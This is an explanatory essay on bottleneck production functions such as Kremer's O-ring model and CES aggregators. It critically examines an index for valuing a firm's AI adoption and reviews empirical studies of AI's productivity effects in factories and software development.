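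A poor step can still ruin the result, because each step's quality is a chance of success and cannot exceed 1, so strong steps cannot offset a weak one. With data quality at 0.3, perfect software and perfect skill would raise the product of the manufacturer's factors only to 0.3. The product can never exceed its lowest factor and is usually well below it.

The difference between a product and a minimum becomes clear when two tasks go wrong. Kremer considers an economy in which the quality of work halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, because each failure halves it. If output followed the minimum and all tasks started out equal, it would fall by 50%, and the second failure would do no further damage. If output followed the harmonic mean of ten equally important tasks, it would fall by only 17%. A manager could therefore investigate which formula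 applies by checking whether a second fault reduces output by the same percentage as the first.

In Kremer's production function, the number of workers has to match the number of tasks, so quantities combine in fixed proportions, while the workers' qualities multiply. Jones is therefore correct to describe the function as Leontief, even though the elasticity of substitution between qualities is one.

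Kremer uses the theory to explain who works with whom. A good worker adds more to a team whose other members are good, so firms with strong teams bid the most for strong recruits. Suppose two firms have two tasks each, and four workers have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires workers of equal quality, the products of their qualities are 0.81 and 0.25, a total of 1.06. If each firm hires one worker of each quality, both products are 0.45 and the total is 0.90. When equals work together, wages rise steeply with skill. With ten tasks and a capital share of one third, a worker who is 5% more skilled and has equally skilled colleagues earns about twice as much.

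This fits several observations, such as the higher pay of secretaries at investment banks and the larger firms in rich countries, though Kremer grants that each could have other causes. These observations are weak evidence that σ is below one. Kremer notes that much of the analysis requires only that one worker's skill raise the value of another's, and this is true at any finite σ in a CES function with constant returns to scale. Workers of similar skill would therefore gather in the same firms even if their tasks were gross substitutes.

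Not all work depends so heavily on its weakest part. Within a country, differences in skill go with only modest differences in wages, but between countries they go with huge differences in productivity. To explain this, Garett Jones adds a second kind of job to Kremer's theory in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*. In these "foolproof" jobs, two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker.

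### What workers do with the time they save

Gans and Goldfarb combine Kremer's product of qualities with a resource that can move, the worker's own time. The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets, a times the hours. Because the qualities multiply, the best plan is to give every task h/n hours. If a machine then takes over k tasks at quality θ, each remaining task gets h/(n − k) hours, and output is proportional to

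θ^k × (a h/(n − k))^(n−k)

Everything the worker still does therefore improves, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Output rises above the original (a h/n)^n if the machine's quality θ exceeds the worker's old quality times ((n − k)/n)^((n−k)/k). When a machine takes over one task out of ten, this factor is 0.39. A machine that does the task 40% as well as the worker did would still raise output, because the other nine tasks each get 11% more time, which multiplies their combined contribution by 1.11^9, or about 2.6.

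That result depends heavily on the assumption that 11% more time makes a task 11% better. If quality rises only with the fifth root of time, the machine has to be 83% as good as the worker. Many tasks probably also have a limit on quality. For example, a form without errors does not get better when someone checks it for another hour.

In this model the worker divides the freed time equally among the remaining tasks, because at an elasticity of one an extra 1% of quality is worth the same in each. When σ was below one, the team instead put the time into the weakest task. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes the remaining tasks as possible bottlenecks that gain value as the others disappear. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can give more care to strategy, and a manager who spends less time on scheduling can prepare better for a difficult negotiation.

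The gains also depend on which tasks a firm automates together. Automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so a firm may wait and then adopt several tools at once, even if the tools improve gradually. According to the newsletter, a firm has an especially strong incentive to automate the last human task, because it then saves the whole wage. Until then, automation can raise the worker's income by making the remaining work more valuable.

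Time saved on one task does not necessarily go to the work that needs it. A law firm may employ fewer lawyers when document review gets faster. Workers may also spend longer on the parts of the job they like. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans models employers who can require a minimum amount of paid time on each task but cannot stop workers from adding more to the tasks they enjoy. An engineer who saves an hour on debugging might spend it polishing a favourite tool while the release still waits for a security review.

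### Chains of AI steps

Checking and trying again can also make up for low quality. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a fixed sequence of steps, each of which a person or an AI system can do. An AI system may run several neighbouring steps in a row, and a person checks only the final result. The paper calls this an AI chain. For example, a data scientist might let an AI system fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then read only the report.

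The whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so the success probabilities multiply as in Kremer's theory. But if the check fails, the AI system starts again. When checking takes t hours and step d succeeds with probability q_d, the expected human time is

t / (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n)

In one of the paper's examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. The AI system succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. If the firm picks the faster method for each step separately, a person does the first two, the AI system does the third with a check, and the total is 35.4 units. If the AI system does all three in one chain, it succeeds in 26% of attempts, but each check of the final result takes only 4 units, so the expected total is 15.6. The firm therefore does best by giving the AI system all three steps, including the middle one, which it usually fails and which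 a person would do faster if that step were handled separately.

The weakest step is not decisive here, because about four unreliable attempts can replace one reliable attempt. This works only if the checker notices every failure, checking the end of a long chain does not take much longer than checking a single step, and each attempt is independent of the one before. If the AI system misreads the same table in the same way every time, more attempts do not help, and the weak step blocks the whole chain.

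The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that suit AI and two that do not. When the two kinds alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the job takes 28 units of time. When the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check covers both and the total falls to 24.2. In an earlier version of the paper, they compare lecturing, where research, slides and examples form one block of preparation, with tutoring, where these tasks alternate with a student's questions. Any CES function of the four scores would give both orders the same result because it ignores the sequence.

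Data on how people use AI fit this account. Demirer and colleagues combined conversation records from Anthropic's Claude with lists of the tasks in 872 occupations and, separately, with descriptions of business processes. In both cases, the steps people give to AI are next to each other far more often than chance would produce. A language model supplied the order of tasks for the occupations, but practitioners had recorded the order in the business processes. These are correlations, and neighbouring steps may also both suit AI because they are similar.

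Steady progress in AI can bring sudden gains because firms reorganise only when longer chains become worthwhile. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until AI quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then uses AI for the easier step alone, and at about 0.92 it hands both steps to AI in one chain. At that point, the benefit of a further small improvement becomes nearly 30 times as large. A single CES function of fixed scores has no such jumps.

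### From rigid firms to a flexible economy

Each firm in this model needs a fixed ratio of people who manage AI to people who work by hand, so its own σ is zero. Demirer and colleagues show that the economy as a whole can still behave like a CES function with σ above zero. They build on work by Hendrik Houthakker (1955) and David Levhari (1968), who showed how differences between firms with fixed input proportions can produce smooth substitution in the aggregate.

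The mechanism is the entry and exit of firms. Suppose that a unit of output sells for 1 and requires half an hour of manual labour plus 0.2/x hours of AI management, where x is how effectively the firm uses AI. If both kinds of labour cost 1 an hour, only firms with x of at least 0.4 can cover their costs. If the wage for AI management falls to 0.5, firms with x between 0.2 and 0.4 can operate too. These firms need more AI management per unit than the others, so the economy uses more of it per hour of manual labour even though no individual firm has changed its proportions.

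The total follows a CES function exactly only if output is distributed across firms in one particular way, which Demirer and colleagues derive. They can derive such a distribution for any σ between zero and one, so the model does not predict the elasticity. The model also needs strong assumptions. Capital must be equally productive everywhere, and firms must differ only in how effectively they use AI. They must all choose the same job design and the same division of work between people and AI before they learn how effective they will be. The weights in the CES function must also fit the time that the tasks require.

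Even then, the result covers only some combinations of inputs, because manual labour is always the same multiple of output and capital is constant, so only AI management can vary independently. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a full CES function of all three inputs would require firms to differ in at least two of their input requirements.

An elasticity estimated for an economy therefore does not describe a firm within it. In this model, the economy's elasticity could be 0.5 even if every firm is strictly limited by its scarcest input. A rigid process in one firm also does not mean that the whole economy is equally rigid, because customers can switch to a competitor that needs less of the scarce input.

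## How has the aggregator been used to value AI adoption in a firm?

Barr designed the AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG) for investors considering buying a company and for managers who want to know how much AI could add to its value. The index scores what a firm already does with AI, compares the score with a ceiling for the firm's industry, and converts the gap into dollars. In the last step, the CES aggregator lowers the dollar figure if the capabilities behind a source of value are uneven. Barr uses ρ = 5, an elasticity of substitution of 1/6, for every firm and every source of value.

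### Six scores and seven pools of value

An analyst first scores the firm from 0 to 10 on six enabling dimensions: data infrastructure, process automation, workforce use of AI, automated decisions, revenue from AI products, and organisational AI capability (leadership, specialists and internal rules). Barr describes what a firm must do to earn a 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 on each. On the workforce dimension, for example, a firm gets 1 if fewer than 5% of its employees use any AI tool and 9 if more than 70% do. JPMorgan Chase gets 8.5 because it has given about 250,000 employees access to its own language-model platform. Zions Bancorporation, a regional bank in the western United States with about 10,000 employees, gets 3.5 because it has disclosed no such platform.

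Barr divides the scores by ten and links each of his seven sources of value, which he calls "value pools", to three of the six dimensions. The fraction of a pool that the firm can expect to realise is

capture = base rate × b × (1 − e^(−3.5g))

The base rate is a constant for each pool, from 0.40 for making money from data to 0.65 for labour productivity. The bottleneck factor b is the CES aggregate of the pool's three scores. The gap g is the industry ceiling minus the firm's average score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The last factor, the gap term, is zero for a firm at the ceiling, 0.50 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.88 at a gap of 0.6. It rises more slowly as the gap grows because Barr assumes some of the remaining gains are easy to get and the rest are not.

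### What the bottleneck removes at Zions

For the labour productivity pool at Zions, a bank with revenue of $3.4 billion a year, Barr assumes that AI could raise productivity by an amount worth 8% of revenue, or $272 million. He multiplies this by 0.515 because a bank of this size has too little data to build its own AI as profitably as a giant bank can. He then applies a capture rate of 0.65 × 0.382 × 0.859, or 21%, which leaves about $30 million a year.

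Barr converts this into a gain in company value by multiplying it by 10, the assumed price per dollar of annual earnings when investors sell the firm. He also multiplies by 0.891, the share of the gain expected within five years, and by 0.71, to account for the risk that the project goes badly. The result is about $190 million.

The bottleneck factor of 0.382 is low almost entirely because the three scores behind it are low, and their unevenness has little effect. The scores are 0.40 for automation, 0.35 for the workforce and 0.42 for organisation. Their plain average is 0.390, so the CES result is only about 2% lower. Using the average would have raised the final figure by about $4 million.

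The table repeats the calculation for all seven pools, with equal weights. (For labour productivity these give 0.383, and Barr reports 0.382.)

| Value pool | Zions's scores | Average | b at ρ = 5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | automation 0.40, workforce 0.35, decisions 0.38 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.9% |
| Working capital | data 0.45, automation 0.40, decisions 0.38 | 0.410 | 0.404 | 1.4% |
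| Risk and compliance | data 0.45, decisions 0.38, organisation 0.42 | 0.417 | 0.411 | 1.4% |
| Labour productivity | automation 0.40, workforce 0.35, organisation 0.42 | 0.390 | 0.383 | 1.8% |
| Customer experience | workforce 0.35, AI revenue 0.28, organisation 0.42 | 0.350 | 0.323 | 7.6% |
| Revenue growth | decisions 0.38, AI revenue 0.28, organisation 0.42 | 0.360 | 0.329 | 8.7% |
| Making money from data | data 0.45, decisions 0.38, AI revenue 0.28 | 0.370 | 0.330 | 10.7% |

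The bottleneck matters only in the three pools that depend on revenue from AI products, where Zions scores 2.8 out of 10. This score has a bottleneck share of 69% to 76% in those pools. It also has the least evidence behind it. Barr based it on the bank's public filings, which mention no products that stand out because of AI, and gave it the lowest of his four evidence grades. A bank that has such products but doesn't advertise them would get the same score. The CES formula gives the lowest score the most influence, but when analysts work from public documents, a low score may only mean that the firm has published little.

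Barr advises managers to fix the weakest link first and writes that improving a strong dimension adds almost nothing while the weak one remains. This is true of very uneven firms. In Zions's labour pool, however, raising the organisation score by 0.1 would lift b by 0.012, even though that score is already the highest of the three. Raising the workforce score by the same amount would lift b by 0.038, and under a plain average either change would add 0.033. The weakest dimension is still the best place to start if the costs are similar, but if training the workforce cost four times as much as improving the organisation, the bank would do better to begin with the organisation.

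JPMorgan's scores run from 7.5 to 8.8, and the formula takes less than 2% off any of its pools. Barr presents this as intended, because the formula is not meant to penalise a balanced firm. It also means that his two main examples provide little evidence about whether the penalty is the right size.

### Three kinds of average in one index

The index combines scores in three ways. The firm's overall score is the arithmetic mean of its six dimensions, which implies an infinite elasticity of substitution. The industry ceiling starts from a weighted geometric mean of six industry features, such as how much of the work is mental and how repeatable the processes are, and this mean has an elasticity of one. Only capture uses CES with ρ = 5, which gives an elasticity of 1/6.

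For commercial banks, the geometric mean is 7.83. Barr multiplies it by 1.198 to allow for progress in AI since his base year, which gives a ceiling of 9.38. Zions's average is 3.80, so its gap is 5.58 points, or 0.558.

Different averages can make sense for different purposes, but Barr applies two to the same six scores, one in b and one in the gap. A strong automation score fully makes up for weak data when he measures how far the firm is from the ceiling, but hardly at all when he measures what the firm can capture.

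Oddly, this means that worse data can make a bank look like a slightly better investment in the labour productivity pool. Suppose Zions's data score fell from 4.5 to 1.0, the level of a firm with only old databases that don't connect. The labour productivity pool does not depend on data infrastructure, so its b would not change. But the bank's average would fall to 3.22, its gap would widen to 0.616, and its predicted gain from labour productivity would rise by 3%.

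The same scores are also used in both the gap and b. For example, the workforce dimension measures how many employees already use AI. A low score is treated in the gap as a sign that much of the benefit is still to come, and in b as a sign that the firm is poorly prepared to get it. Both can be true, but a firm that has not started using AI may be perfectly able to start. The index does not separately measure that ability within b, although Barr adjusts the timing of the gains for data readiness and the firm's capacity to change.

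### Why middling gaps pay best

Barr's most prominent conclusion is that the best returns come from firms in the middle, not from those furthest behind. He calls the opposite belief the "wide gap fallacy." His conclusion follows from the capture formula alone. As a firm improves, b rises and the gap term falls. Their product is close to zero for a firm with very low scores, zero for a firm at the ceiling, and positive in between, so it must peak somewhere in the middle.

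For a firm with the same score e on every dimension, b equals e. If the ceiling is c, capture is proportional to

e × (1 − e^(−3.5(c − e)))

where the e raised to a power is the mathematical constant 2.718 and the other two are the score. Setting the slope to zero gives the condition exp(3.5(c − e)) = 1 + 3.5e. With the bank ceiling of 0.938, the solution is a score of about 0.61. The table treats each bank as if its scores were even.

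| Score | Gap | Gap term | b × gap term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.738 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 0.38 (Zions) | 0.558 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 (Wells Fargo) | 0.338 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 0.82 (JPMorgan) | 0.116 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.938 (ceiling) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The peak depends little on the constant 3.5, moving only from 0.56 to 0.65 across the range of 2 to 5 that Barr tests. It doesn't depend on the choice of aggregator either, because a plain average, a minimum and a CES function all give the same b when the scores are even. The peak in the middle is therefore not evidence for bottlenecks.

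To support the conclusion, Barr compares the gaps of fourteen companies with their predicted value per dollar of cost and finds a weak, statistically insignificant correlation of 0.22. But the predicted values come from the same model, so the correlation describes the model rather than the companies. Barr himself calls the pattern a mathematical property of the framework and leaves it to future studies to test whether real firms follow it.

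Barr's leading illustration compares JPMorgan and Zions. In the median simulation, JPMorgan gains $44.4 billion over five years and Zions gains $0.88 billion, even though Zions's gap is nearly five times as large. Barr attributes the difference to JPMorgan's own AI, its scale and its better chance of carrying out the plan. But size alone accounts for most of the difference, since JPMorgan has 52 times Zions's revenue and about 50 times its predicted gain. Barr sets the project's cost at 1.2% of revenue for both banks, so each dollar spent returns about $21 at JPMorgan and $22 at Zions.

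The dollar figures are also unstable. For Wells Fargo, which has the most favourable score of the three banks, Barr's case study gives a gain of $1.4 to $2.1 billion, while his simulation gives $20.9 to $52.3 billion. He warns that the case studies are illustrative and predate his last update to the industry ceilings. The update explains little of the difference, since the unadjusted ceiling of 7.83 would only reduce the gap term for Wells Fargo from 0.69 to 0.47.

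### Ten firms, three formulas, one correlation

Barr tested the index on ten companies outside finance. He scored each company as it stood at the end of 2021, using only documents from that time, and compared the scores with the change in each company's profit margin from 2021 to 2023. The Spearman rank correlation between the two was 0.818, where 1 means both rank the companies in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

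He then repeated the test with the scores combined by CES with ρ = 5, by the minimum and by the plain average. All three gave a rank correlation of 0.818, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the firms, and that order was the same under each formula. The test therefore doesn't distinguish between value following the weakest dimension and value following the average.

Barr explains the tie by saying that no firm in the test has a score near zero, and that the choice of formula makes no difference when all scores exceed 2. His table lists five of the firms, however, and Ford's lowest score is 1.5. Ford's CES result is 2.21, 27% below its plain average of 3.02, but Ford ranks last of the five under either formula.

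The correlation is weaker evidence for the index than it looks. In the rounded margin changes in Barr's table, HCA Healthcare and the distributor Ferguson tie at a gain of one percentage point, and Target and Ford tie at a loss of two. Spearman's method normally gives tied firms the same rank, which lowers the correlation to 0.77. Ranking each tied pair in the order the index predicts gives the figure of 0.818, and unrounded margins might justify that order. Barr's paper also reports a probability below 0.001 of getting such a result by chance. *AITG Framework* (Barr, 2026), the guide to his published code, gives a probability below 0.004, which is correct for ten firms and a correlation of 0.818.

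A bigger problem is that three of the ten companies sell software: Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce and ServiceNow. They have the three highest scores and the three largest increases in margin. Among the other seven companies, the rank correlation is only about 0.33, which could easily be chance. The test may show little more than that software companies used a lot of AI in 2021 and did well in the next two years.

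Barr cannot distinguish between the formulas using the real firms, so he adds three invented firms with very low scores on one or two dimensions. One has five scores of 8 and a single score of 1. Its plain average is 6.83, and Barr reports a CES result of 2.78. This confirms that the formulas give different results for firms with very uneven scores, but not which formula is right, because invented firms have no profits to compare with the predictions.

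Some of these figures are also wrong, or rest on weights that Barr does not use elsewhere. For the firm with five 8s and a 1, equal weights give 1.43, not 2.78. Another table, which shows how the results change with ρ, lists 1.82 at ρ = 8 for a firm with four scores of 7 and two of 2. That is impossible if the weights sum to one, because the result cannot fall below the lowest score. Equal weights would give 2.29. The errors do not change the general pattern, but an investor who used these numbers would get the size of the penalty wrong.

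### Why not simply use the minimum?

Barr gives two reasons for preferring CES to the minimum, which would let the weakest score decide without requiring a choice of ρ. First, an analyst's error in the lowest score passes straight into the minimum, while CES spreads some of the weight over the other scores. Second, he considers the minimum fragile when a score is at or near zero.

The first reason holds mainly for firms with no serious bottleneck, where the choice between a minimum and an average matters least. In Zions's labour pool, the lowest score has a share of 52%, so a 10% error in it moves b by about 5% instead of 10%. The manufacturer's data score has a share of 99%, so CES barely reduces the effect of an error in it.

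Errors of this kind are likely. When two teams of analysts scored seven of the companies, their rankings broadly agreed for data, automation and organisation, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less for automated decisions and AI revenue, where tau was 0.68. AI revenue produced all of Zions's larger penalties.

The second reason attributes a problem with CES to the minimum. The minimum of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 is 0, but CES needs Barr's floor of 0.01 to handle a zero score, and that floor then determines the result. For a firm with two perfect scores and a zero, b is about 0.012 at ρ = 5, and raising the floor to 0.05 would increase b to 0.062.

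### Where ρ = 5 comes from

Barr says he chose ρ = 5 by a grid search, trying many values and keeping the one that best fit data from the Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015), a survey of how software projects turn out. He also says that at this value a single score of 0.3 lowers the result by about 70%. For his pools of three dimensions, however, the reduction is 63% with equal weights.

The Standish Group sorted more than 25,000 projects from 2011 to 2015 into three classes. In 2015, 29% were successful, 52% were "challenged" and 19% failed. These shares are not enough to estimate ρ, because the same number of projects could fall short whether most have several weak capabilities and substitution is easy, or most have only one and substitution is hard. A researcher would need to know how each project scored on several capabilities and how much of its potential value it delivered.

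The shares also depend on what counts as success. Under the older definition, a project had to be on time, on budget and delivered with the planned features, and 36% of projects passed in 2015. *Key Lessons from Standish's 2015 Chaos Report* (2015) explains that Standish replaced the third condition that year with a measure of what the customer got out of the project, because projects could meet all three conditions and still leave the customer unhappy. Under the new definition, 29% passed. If the 70% loss in Barr's account comes from the 71% of projects that were not successful, it is a share of projects, not the share of value that one weak capability destroys.

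Standish also publishes a list of what makes projects succeed. According to The Process Group's *What is the Success Potential of Your Projects?*, the list comes from surveys and interviews of IT managers. It could help choose the weights because it shows what managers think is important, but it cannot show how well strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, which ρ measures.

Barr varies ρ from 3 to 8 as evidence that its exact value is unimportant. The order of the companies stays the same, and the predicted gain for Ferguson changes by no more than 12% in either direction. That range corresponds to elasticities between 1/4 and 1/9, so every value in it assumes that substitution is hard. It leaves out the harmonic mean, the geometric mean and the plain average. Other assumptions affect the final figure far more. Barr attributes 50% of the uncertainty in value per dollar of cost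 to the price at which investors can sell the firm, 44% to the assumed capture rates, and less than 1% to the gap between the firm and its ceiling.

Barr acknowledges many of these weaknesses. He says a single ρ may exaggerate bottlenecks between capabilities that can replace each other and understate them between those that can't, and he suggests estimating separate elasticities. He grants that successful firms may use more AI because they can afford it, so the correlation with margins does not show that AI raised them. His own team scored the firms after the results were known. Events unrelated to AI also hit three of the ten firms, including an inventory write-down at Target and a new labour contract at UPS. He considers ten firms too few to confirm anything and calls for a study of at least 100, with new scores every quarter.

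A larger sample will settle the choice of formula only if it includes firms that the formulas rank differently. For example, the manufacturer with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.70, while a firm with 0.6 on all three dimensions averages 0.60. At ρ = 5, the manufacturer's score falls to 0.37 and the other firm's stays at 0.60. If firms like the manufacturer regularly gained more from AI than firms with uniform scores like these, Barr's value of ρ would be too high.

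## Do the gains from AI depend on the capabilities around it?

Economists have studied this question in samples far larger than Barr's ten firms. They usually test a simpler claim than Barr's, that a technology raises output more in firms that already have something else, such as skilled staff. They call this a complement.

### Predictive analytics in American factories

Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021, *The Power of Prediction*) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey more than 30,000 manufacturing plants about predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast demand, production or staffing. The law required plants to answer, and they reported on both 2010 and 2015. Almost three quarters already used such models in 2010.

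Among plants in the same narrow industry with similar labour, capital, materials and management, users sold 1.45% more than non-users, or about $464,000 a year for an average plant. Almost all of the gain went to plants with certain complements.

| Complement | Gain from analytics with it | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment in the top tenth of plants | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of staff with a degree in the top quarter | 2.9% | 0.5% |
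| Production designed for a steady flow of similar goods | 3.1% | 0.1% |

None of the gains in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The evidence that analytics caused higher sales is stronger for the average gain than for the contrasts in the table. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found higher sales at plants that used more analytics because regulators made them collect data, and plants that adopted between 2010 and 2015 did not pull clearly ahead of non-adopters until 2014. The contrasts, however, compare plants that may differ in other ways. The production design contrast is the most convincing, because fewer than 0.7% of plants a year switched to steady-flow production, so few can have switched to suit their software. The computer equipment contrast is significant only at the 10% level.

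Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that analytics produces gains only when a plant has at least one of the three complements. Under a weakest-link rule, the plant would need all three. If any one is enough, the complements can substitute for each other. The survey cannot settle the question, because combinations of complements added no usable variation to the estimates.

Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012), in *Three-Way Complementarities*, studied a combination of practices. They followed 189 firms over 11 years as they adopted software for managing staff, and surveyed them about performance pay and their use of data on employees. The software was associated with a large productivity premium in firms that had both other practices, and with a smaller benefit on its own. Productivity rose when the software went live, sometimes years after the purchase, so firms are unlikely to have bought it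 because they were already doing well.

Performance pay can make people work harder or attract better people. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu attributed the whole effect to better people in an earlier version of their paper, *Testing Three-Way Complementarities* (2009). The capability that the other firms lacked may therefore have been good staff rather than a pay scheme.

### What a positive interaction shows

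These studies look for a positive interaction: the gain from one practice is larger when the other is present. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave this idea a general form in the 1990s to explain why manufacturers adopt new practices in clusters. For analytics and skilled staff, it requires that

value(both) − value(skill only) ≥ value(analytics only) − value(neither)

A function is supermodular if it has this property for every pair of practices. The condition is weak. A minimum and a product of scores both satisfy it, and so does a plain average, for which the two sides are equal.

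For the CES aggregator, differentiating the slope from earlier once more gives

∂²b/∂e_i∂e_j = (1/σ) × (∂b/∂e_i)(∂b/∂e_j)/b

This is positive at every finite σ, so raising one capability can increase the marginal value of the other even when the two are gross substitutes. The table shows the effect of raising one of two equally weighted capabilities from 0.3 to 0.9, with the other at either 0.3 or 0.9.

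| Elasticity σ | Rise in b, other at 0.3 | Rise in b, other at 0.9 | Same gains in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% and 50% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 87% and 61% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 73% and 73% |
| 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 50% and 100% |
| 1/6 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 15% and 161% |

A strong partner increases the gain in points in every row except the first. It increases the percentage gain only when σ is below one, because the interaction in log b has the same sign as ρ.

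The positive interactions that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found do not show that σ is below one. They measured the logarithm of sales, so the interactions would show this if a plant's sales were a CES function of analytics and skill, but plants make nearly all their sales without analytics. Suppose two plants each sell $100 million, and forecasts add value according to the geometric mean, where σ is exactly one. If the forecasts add $520,000 at the plant with weak skills, they add $900,000 at the plant with strong skills. Sales rise by 0.52% at the first plant and 0.90% at the second, so the interaction is positive even though σ is one.

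A three-way interaction is even less informative about σ. In the logarithm of a CES function, it equals 2ρ² times the product of three positive slopes, so it is positive whether the inputs are gross complements or gross substitutes, and zero only at σ = 1.

### Industrial AI lowers output before it raises it

The returns to AI can be negative at first, even in firms that chose to adopt it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2021 round of the same Census survey, which covers machine vision, AI-enabled robots and other systems that predate generative AI. In 2021, 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

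The 2025 paper estimates how a one-standard-deviation increase in an index of AI use affects productivity, the output a plant gets from all its inputs. The estimated loss is 1.33% among plants with similar technology, staff and management, and about 2% in a separate data set that follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017.

A third method estimates a productivity loss of 44%. It uses whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI, and assumes that their answer is related to the plant's productivity only through AI adoption. The estimate applies only to plants that adopt AI because the expertise is available, about 3% of the sample, so it should not be applied to a typical factory. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitised, which may explain their large loss.

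Among firms that survived, those using AI in 2017 had faster growth in jobs, sales and output per worker over the next four years. Economists call an initial dip followed by a recovery a J-curve. Researchers who stopped measuring too early would mistake the cost of reorganising for a permanent bottleneck. McElheran and colleagues found direct signs of that cost, including larger stocks of half-finished goods and more spending on robots.

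The productivity dip was shallower in plants with steady-flow production, the design that also helped plants benefit from analytics, and in firms that sought growth in new markets. It was much deeper in plants at least 25 years old, where more AI use reduced structured management practices, such as having production workers review performance figures, by 0.83 standard deviations. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this decline accounts for about half of the older plants' productivity loss.

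AI adoption can thus weaken a capability that the plant depended on. Barr's index would not have accounted for a large part of what went wrong at the older plants, because it scores a firm's capabilities before an investment and treats them as fixed while AI is introduced.

### From AI-written code to released software

In software development, researchers can follow a gain from one stage of work to the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

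The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code under supervision, and autonomous agents complete assigned tasks alone. In the table, a commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Stage | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from interactive agents | Output with all three, as a multiple |
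|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 3.9 |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 1.3 |

Developers may adopt a tool just before a busy period. To check whether this explains the gains in commits, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, was associated with a 23% increase. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the gains but not most of them.

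The figures for releases are less certain. They cover only the small minority of developers who had released something before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor G and effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

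(θ G^(−ρ) + 1 − θ)^(−1/ρ)

where θ is the bottleneck share of the earlier output before the change. With θ at one half, ten times as much code raises the next stage's output 3.2 times at σ = 1 but only 1.26 times at σ = 0.25. Demirer and colleagues find that their estimates fit an elasticity of 0.25, or ρ = 3.

Shrinking gains alone do not show that σ is low. Autocomplete's 228% gain in lines becomes a 51% gain in files either if σ is 0.25 and θ is 0.73 or if σ is 1 and θ is 0.35. The shape of the decline over several stages is more informative. Demirer and colleagues prove that if θ and σ are the same at every stage, the fraction of the log gain that survives each step rises along the chain when σ is below one, stays constant when σ equals one, and falls when σ is above one.

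For autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, the surviving fractions are 35%, 75%, 34%, 122% and 76%, which neither rise nor fall steadily. The 122% arises because projects grew slightly more than pull requests, a difference within the margin of error. The lack of a trend does not refute an elasticity of 0.25, because the stages probably differ in θ, but it does mean that the estimate depends on the rest of the model and cannot be seen in the fractions alone.

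The model also holds human effort at each stage constant. As shown earlier, when people can move freely to the slow task, their combined output behaves as if ρ were at most one. An apparent ρ of 3 suggests that developers did not shift enough time from coding to review, or that the counts at the early stages overstate the work done. Lines of code plausibly overstate it, since AI agents tend to write longer programs than people for the same purpose.

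### When the bottleneck moves

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores. Since mid-2025 the number has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, slightly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four stores, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. If users need time, the scarce input is now their attention, which no developer's readiness score would include.

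Some of the remaining human steps may be temporary. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical, mechanical tasks that people do because AI is not good at them.

Scientific work may similarly shift from producing ideas to checking them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. The paper reflects the expectations of people who build such systems and does not measure the shift.

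If hypotheses arrive faster than laboratories can test them, a backlog builds up even if testing has not slowed. Science can still benefit, because scientists with more ideas to choose from can test the most promising ones, which makes each experiment more valuable. Estimating σ therefore requires data on how many useful results the laboratories produced, as well as how many ideas were waiting.

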